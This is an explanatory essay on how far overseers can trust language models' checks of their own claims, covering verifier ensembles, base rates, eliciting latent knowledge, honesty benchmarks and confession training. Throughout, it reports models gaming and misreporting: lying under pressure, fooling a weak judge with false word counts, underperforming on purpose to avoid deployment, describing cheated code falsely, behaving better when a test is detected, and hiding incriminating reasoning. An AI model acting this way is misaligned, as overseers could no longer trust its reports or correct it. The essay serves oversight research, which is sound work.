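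A reviewer that rejects many answers can find most errors and still be of little use. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), self-review caught more errors than a reviewer from another model family, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers and did not significantly improve accuracy. The other reviewer did significantly improve accuracy, and 43% of its rejections led to a repair, compared with 15% for self-review.

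Self-review did little harm, but only because the model that revised the answers usually ignored the review. The review wrongly rejected 18 correct answers, and the model repeated the correct answer 15 times and gave a wrong one three times. If it had changed its answer every time, accuracy would have been lower than with no review.

### Combining weak verifiers

Weaver, a method introduced in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025), combines many unreliable verifiers into a stronger one. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question 100 times, then checked the answers with 33 other models that had 7 to 72 billion weights. Some were language models acting as judges, and others were reward models, which are trained to score answers.

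Weaver gives more weight to more accurate verifiers. Suppose half of all answers are correct, one verifier is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The accurate verifier accepts an answer and the other two reject it. If their errors are independent, the odds that the answer is correct are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4 to 1

The answer is therefore 80% likely to be correct, although a simple vote would reject it.

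Without an answer key, Weaver has to estimate each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree. Two accurate verifiers will agree often because both are usually right, while one that guesses will agree with the others only by chance. An algorithm searches for the accuracies that best reproduce the observed agreement. It also needs the overall share of correct answers, which it estimates from labels for 1% of the questions. But verifiers that make the same mistakes also agree, so Weaver may overrate them.

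The table gives average accuracy on one maths test and three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 68.4% |
| 100 answers, self-verification | 68.2% |
| 100 answers, majority vote | 72.2% |
| 100 answers, Weaver | 87.7% |
| 100 answers, perfect verifier | 91.9% |

(The published average for self-verification is 66.9%, but the scores on the four tests average 68.2%.)

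Saad-Falcon and colleagues use "generation-verification gap" to mean how far a method falls short of a perfect verifier, so a smaller gap is better here. The gap is 4.2 points for Weaver and 19.7 points for the majority vote.

Self-verification did not help Llama, so Weaver's success is not evidence that Llama recognizes its own errors. The three knowledge tests are multiple-choice, so 100 attempts will often include the right option by luck. A verifier that can answer the question itself will then pick that option, so some of the gain may reflect abilities that Llama lacks.

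Running so many verifiers takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a classifier with 400 million weights to imitate Weaver's scores. The classifier kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy.

### When checking cannot help

Even a perfect verifier cannot select an answer that the model never generates. In the Weaver experiment, all 100 attempts were wrong on 8% of the questions. The model can abstain from such questions or pass them on. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to decide, before answering, whether to try a question or delegate it to a stronger model. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B made the right decision on 87.8% of maths questions, though trying every question would have been the right decision on about 82%.

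Filtering also fails when every answer repeats the same misconception, and it may fail when the verifier shares that misconception. More samples do not fix a verifier's mistakes. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that verifier-guided search performs worse as problems become more complex.

Training a model on answers it has approved can give its first attempts the benefit of checking, much as FLORA trains a generator to follow its verifier. But this training adds no new information, and the benefit soon runs out. *Mind the Gap* repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on school maths answers they had accepted themselves. The gap between generation and verification fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters.

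The 7-billion-parameter model's answers also became less varied. It became more likely to find a correct answer in a few attempts but less likely to find one in many. The researchers suggest that the verifier rejects some rare correct answers, so the model settles on wrong ones. The model also trains on any falsehood that passes the check and may memorize it, as happened with false statements in rewarded reasoning.

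## Can overseers rely on a model's checks of its own statements?

A model's checks can help an overseer decide which claims to verify first, but they cannot certify that a claim is true or that the model is honest. The overseer splits the model's output into separate claims, asks the model in a fresh context whether each one is true, and treats a rejection as a warning. This is simple to do, but it is harder to know how strongly a rejection, or the lack of one, indicates whether a claim is true.

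### Flaws that a model detects but does not describe

People who train a model by rating its answers can reward only what they can judge. Scalable oversight is the problem of giving useful feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether models could help. They fine-tuned OpenAI models to summarize one aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had flaws, and describe a flaw. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model wrote in its critique that the setting was actually a video game. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't.

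The researchers also wanted to know whether the models could detect flaws that their critiques left out. They compared three abilities by the quality of the summary that each one produced:

- **Generation.** The model writes one summary.
- **Discrimination.** The model writes two summaries and keeps the one it scores as less likely to have a flaw.
- **Critique.** The model writes two summaries and a critique of each. A person rates how serious the critiques are, and the summary with the less serious one wins.

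If discrimination leads to better summaries than critique does, the model's scores contain information that is missing from its critiques. Discrimination did better than critique on summaries and logic puzzles but worse on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same size from the weakest model to the strongest, which gave no sign that more capable models would begin to describe every flaw they could detect.

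A positive gap does not prove that a model has found a specific flaw and left it out. Saunders and colleagues point out that the model might give a summary a low score only because it recognizes the style of someone who often writes flawed ones. An unexplained rejection is still useful for a book title, which anyone can look up, but it helps much less with a long argument because the overseer does not know where to look for the flaw.

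### A verifier that predicts what people will believe

Developers often train a verifier on human judgments, which creates a problem when people cannot tell what is true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem with an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. The system's predictor forecasts what a camera will show if the system takes certain actions, and people choose the actions whose forecast looks good. But a forecast can look good because the actions include tampering with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, or it could not forecast the picture correctly.

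The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers would train it on cases where people are confident of the answer and hope that it also answers truthfully in harder cases.

Two kinds of reporter could do well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's information into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

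| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from a person watching the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it and feeds the camera a false picture | No | Yes | Yes |

If training covers only the first two situations, both reporters always answer correctly, so training does not favour either. If it also includes the third, training favours the human simulator because the label is mistaken.

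The same could happen to a model that learns to check facts. If its raters share a misconception, it gets more reward for accepting the misconception than for rejecting it. Raters can avoid this by looking facts up, but not when nobody can check a claim, which is when an overseer most needs a verifier. A probe has the same weakness if the people who label its training data are wrong.

Christiano and colleagues show that training could produce a human simulator, but they don't show that it usually would. They look for the worst case by having one person propose a training method and another describe a situation in which it would fail. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* continues this exercise. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a human simulator can ignore most of that state. The counterexample is a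 reporter that uses the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would consider possible, so its answers would change with the state without revealing what the state represents.

### How many warnings are correct?

Even an accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms when false claims are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and a checker rejects 88% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones. It flags 88 false claims and 180 true ones, so only about a third of its warnings are correct. But of the 732 claims it accepts, 12 are false, or 1.6%, compared with 10% before the check.

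These rejection rates are for GPT 5.4 on basketball scores from around 2013, and Davidson and colleagues supplied the false scores. A model's own errors are probably harder for it to reject. For example, Llama-3-8B caught only 37% of its own false answers in the test by Valjakka and colleagues.

The table shows how the result for 1,000 claims changes with the checker and the share of false claims. The checker rejects 20% of true claims in every row.

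| False claims | False claims rejected | Claims flagged | False among flagged | False claims missed | False among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 268 | 33% | 12 | 1.6% |
| 10% | 37% | 217 | 17% | 63 | 8.0% |
| 1% | 88% | 207 | 4% | 1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 88% | 540 | 81% | 60 | 13.0% |

The last row matters for self-checks because GPT 5.4 stated the correct score for only half of these games. If it wrote the scores itself, about half of the claims would be false. Even if it rejected its own errors as often as it rejected the researchers' false scores, 13% of the claims it accepted would be wrong. It might also raise fewer false alarms, because it would probably accept a true score more readily if it had generated that score.

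The checker in the first row has an accuracy of 80.8%, compared with 90% for accepting every claim. But it is still worth using if a false alarm takes someone a minute of searching to resolve and a missed falsehood ends up in a medical record.

False alarms also tend to fall on claims about recent events, because a model has no stored information about what happened after its training, so real news can look invented. *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case at a small firm that uses AI to filter news. The filter picked out a real announcement from Anthropic about a standard for operating laboratory equipment, but a later screening step dismissed it as a probable hallucination. Opening the web page confirmed that the announcement was real. An overseer who deleted every rejected claim would tend to lose the newest and least familiar facts.

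### Comparing statements under pressure with beliefs

The false claims discussed so far have been mistakes. A model can also contradict its own answer to a neutral question because the situation encourages it to. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens. It defines a lie as a statement that conflicts with what the speaker believes and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. By this definition, a confabulation is not a lie, because the model has no contrary belief, and a model that sincerely repeats a misconception is inaccurate but honest.

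The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each about a fact that researchers can verify, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. Each test has three steps:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal.
2. Neutral prompts ask the model about the same fact three times, in most cases without the pressure. For yes-or-no facts, two further questions test whether related answers agree.
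3. Another language model extracts the position taken in each response, and a program compares them.

If the neutral answers agree with each other but contradict the statement under pressure, the example counts as a lie. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six types of pressure. In one, the model has to maintain a falsehood it has already told. In another, the prompt privately gives the model the facts and encourages it to give the user a false account, so there is no need to ask the model what it believes.

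Published lie rates for ten models ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computation were more accurate but tended to lie more. Part of that trend may come from how lying was measured. A model that answers inconsistently when asked neutrally is treated as having no belief, so it cannot be counted as lying, and smaller models were inconsistent more often. The automated labels also matched human labels in only 86.4% of 150 test cases.

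The researchers then asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, using a follow-up prompt meant to remove the pressure. Excluding evasive answers, its admissions and denials matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. This suggests that a direct question can reveal many lies. But the agreement rate does not separate lies that GPT-4o denied from honest statements that it wrongly called lies.

The neutral questions worked because the pressure to lie came from the prompt, and the researchers had removed it. A fresh context removes such pressure, whether it comes from a user, a system prompt or the model's earlier answer, but not a tendency to lie that training has built into the weights.

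More recent models do better on some honesty tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, gives MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Applied (2026) reports from Anthropic's June card that the rate of dishonest code summaries fell to 4.6%, from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes that model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt asked it to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the falsehood to be fairly harmless. Yet it was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, so honesty in one kind of situation does not reliably predict honesty in another.

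### Rewarding a model for admitting what it did

Developers can also train a model to report its own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores this report for honesty. The score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting that it cheated.

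Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. The share of violations that it concealed or overlooked depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model being trained learned to exploit this by writing "(12)" after a sentence of a different length. During training, its answers fooled the judge more often, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its failures.

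*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the same judge could be easy to fool when it grades a task and still reward honesty when it grades a confession. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance, so training favours the trick. Suppose also that a false denial would get past the confession judge half of the time. The model still does better to confess if the judge accepts an honest confession more than half of the time. That is likely when the model can point to the trick in its own code, because confirming one admitted fault is much easier than searching a whole program for faults.

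The argument is weaker when a model reports that it did nothing wrong, or admits a small fault and leaves out a serious one. To refute such a report, the judge has to examine the entire answer, the task that confessions were supposed to make easier. Honest reporting remains the model's best strategy only as long as it cannot predict which omissions the judge will miss.

Training mainly changed the model's confessions about bad behaviour that had really occurred. The model became more likely to call the behaviour a failure, where before it had often expressed uncertainty. The opposite happened in one test, which gave the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose by telling it that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. After training, the model often admitted to submitting wrong answers without explicitly saying that it did so to stay below the threshold, so an overseer would not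 learn its reason.

A confession differs from a check in a fresh context because the model can still see its answer and draw on the reasoning behind it. This helps it report a shortcut it took, but helps less with confabulation. According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, for example when the model did not realize its mistake. A model that has invented a book title and treats it as real would not report an error, though it may still reject the title in a new conversation. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer the confession template's questions honestly and leave out a problem they don't cover.

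### When a falsehood is deliberate

If a model has confabulated, a fresh question about the claim gives it another chance to get the fact right. If it has deliberately misled the user, a correct verdict also depends on whether it answers honestly, and it may accept the claim even when it has all the information it needs to reject it.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative test that illustrates the danger of relying on a model's own account. In the test, Claude Fable 5.2 worked on programming tasks that it could cheat on. Its descriptions of its solutions seemed so honest that peralice at first suspected the graders of wrongly reporting cheating. Peralice then looked more closely and found that the descriptions gave slightly different numbers from the code, and the differences changed what the solution did. A reviewer who had read only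 the descriptions would not have known they were false.

Fable 5.2 also behaved differently when it had reason to think it was being tested. In one task, it cheated in 34% of attempts, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a few days' work on a single task, so the exact figures may not generalize.

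*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, an analysis of the model's internal processing linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. cheema notes that Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so it might make the results look better or worse. A direct question about whether an earlier statement was a lie looks very much like a test, so a truthful reply is weak evidence of what the model would do in ordinary use.

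Overseers can instead look for the truth in a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. OpenAI concludes that developers also need other ways to audit models.

Training models to admit mistakes may also make them more willing to admit deliberate deception. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites an experiment in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions were also more willing to admit hidden objectives when researchers later questioned them in adversarial tests. This is encouraging, but researchers can count such admissions only when they already know about the objective, usually because they gave it to the model. They have no similar record to check against when an objective arose by accident.

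### What training does to the check

A model's tendency to admit errors can change even when nobody trains it to conceal them. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* using Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target. They started with a small Qwen model that had learned from examples to admit when its solution failed. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward that did not depend on these admissions, and repeated the training 20 times with different random seeds.

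The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. When the models did not admit a failure, they either stopped without comment or presented the wrong solution as correct. The average admission rate fell only from 68% before training to 63% afterwards, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the spread.

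Very small differences in training could produce large differences in admission rates. In the most extreme case, the researchers saved one model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times, changing only the randomness in its later attempts. The final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%.

A control experiment suggests that behaviour can drift when the training does not constrain it, as happened with admitting failure. The researchers taught models to use the phrase "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to use it. After reinforcement learning, its frequency varied between 0% and 90%. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

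Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalizing a model for moving away from its original behaviour on failed attempts. This lowered the small models' success at the puzzles, though a larger model with 7 billion weights improved slightly. The rate of admitting errors also varied in that model and in one with 32 billion weights, but so did their success rates. All of these models are much smaller than leading commercial systems. Still, an overseer who has measured how often one version of a model admits its errors should measure again for the next version, even if the developer used the same training recipe.

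Rewarding a model for passing the check creates a different problem. In the example of 1,000 claims, the checker accepts 720 true claims and 12 false ones. If a developer trains the model on the accepted claims, its output should at first become more accurate. But the model may also repeat the 12 falsehoods, and if the checker's verdicts stay the same, it will accept them again. The model's pass rate will have gone up, but the check won't warn overseers about those errors. Continued training can also teach the model to produce new falsehoods of the kind that the checker accepts.

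Training the verifier to agree with the generator is no safer, since the verifier may learn to accept the generator's errors. Rewarding the verifier for human approval may turn it into a human simulator, which predicts what people would judge to be true. A developer can limit these effects by keeping one check out of training and comparing its results with independently verified facts.

Separating the reporter from the model that answers users may also help. In *Split Personality Training*, the reporter is a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that researchers switch on only after the model has answered. Training the adapter cannot change the main answers, because it is off while the model writes them. Confession training, by contrast, adjusts the same weights that produce the answers. A separate adapter does not guarantee an honest report, because its training still needs some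 way to tell honest reports from dishonest ones.

### Deciding what to verify

The evidence supports using a model's checks for triage, or deciding which claims to verify first. In the base-rate example, a person who looks up the 268 flagged claims will find 88 of the 100 false ones, while looking up 268 claims at random would find about 27. Even the weaker checker, which flags 217 claims, catches 37 of the false ones, compared with about 22 in a random selection of the same size. Checks are useful for triage as long as the model rejects false claims at a higher rate than true ones, even if many of its rejections are wrong.

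Overseers should verify flagged claims against something outside the model, such as a library catalogue, a database or the code itself. Asking the same model again, or asking a second model, is a poor substitute because either may repeat the error.

An overseer also needs to look up a random sample of the accepted claims, because nothing else will reveal how many falsehoods the check misses. The sample must be large when misses are rare. If 12 of 732 accepted claims are false, a random sample of 100 has a 17% chance of containing none of them.

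The evidence does not support treating a claim as verified because the model accepted it. If 1.6% of accepted claims are false and the errors are independent, a report with 50 accepted claims has about a 55% chance of containing at least one false claim. That risk may be tolerable in a reading list that someone will check anyway, but not in a legal filing.

Consistent answers don't prove that a model is honest. A contradiction between what a model says under pressure and how it answers a neutral question gives the overseer something to investigate. But if the two answers agree, the model may be honest, sincerely wrong, or repeating a lie.
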